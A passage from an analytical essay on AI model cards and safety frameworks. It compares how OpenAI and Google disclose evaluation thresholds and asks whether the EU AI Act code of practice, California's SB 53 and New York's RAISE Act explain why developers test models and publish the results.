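The Astra card addresses much of the complaint about purpose and method. For example, OpenAI explains that the UK AI Security Institute's tests used simulated tools with no real network access, and that Astra sometimes noticed inaccuracies in the simulation. OpenAI also says that Apollo Research had fast access to the model and its visible reasoning on only two of its three days of testing. These details help readers judge how far to trust the results, and both organisations' caveats appear beside their findings.

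Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon gives only a one-line assurance about the red-team results. This is close to the kind of reporting that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues criticized, because it omits the launch thresholds and how close the model came to missing them.

Even detailed cards often don't explain what a bad result would have changed. OpenAI says that Astra had to pass "blocking" alignment evaluations before employees could use it widely, but the section that introduces these evaluations doesn't give the passing score. OpenAI's own 2024 white paper on red teaming called for thresholds set by outsiders. Until cards include thresholds like these, readers can see that a developer tested seriously but can't check whether it would have accepted almost any result.

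### Laws as a rival explanation

A developer might also test for a risk because the law requires it to. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

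The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They must report on each model to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators test it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

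California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

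OpenAI was already testing for weapons and cyberattacks in 2022, before these laws, so they can't explain why developers began. At first, legislators probably built on what companies had published. The laws more plausibly explain why developers kept testing and put the results in writing.

Harmful manipulation is a better test of the safety documents' influence. Google added a critical level for it to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU published its code of practice. The timing is consistent with the law having mattered, but Google had already studied manipulation for years. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before the code was final, but it later signed the code, which requires it to assess manipulation. Because these assessments go to the EU's AI Office, the public may learn little about them.

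When a safety document matches a legal requirement, the match can mislead readers about why the material was included, as the Astra card's section on internal use shows. OpenAI attributes that section to its own Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face incident. California's SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use and may have played some part, but OpenAI's stated reasons explain the specific measures much better.

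The laws also don't explain why developers test for emotional reliance or election misinformation, since these harms are well below the catastrophic scale that SB 53 covers. And the laws leave out many of the models that Chae and colleagues studied. The EU's strictest duties generally apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's to those trained with more than 10^26. A smaller model that anyone can download and retrain may fall below both thresholds.

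SB 53 could encourage developers to promise less, because a company that writes "will pause" takes on a legal risk that it would largely avoid by writing "may consider pausing." California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. They found that most frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.
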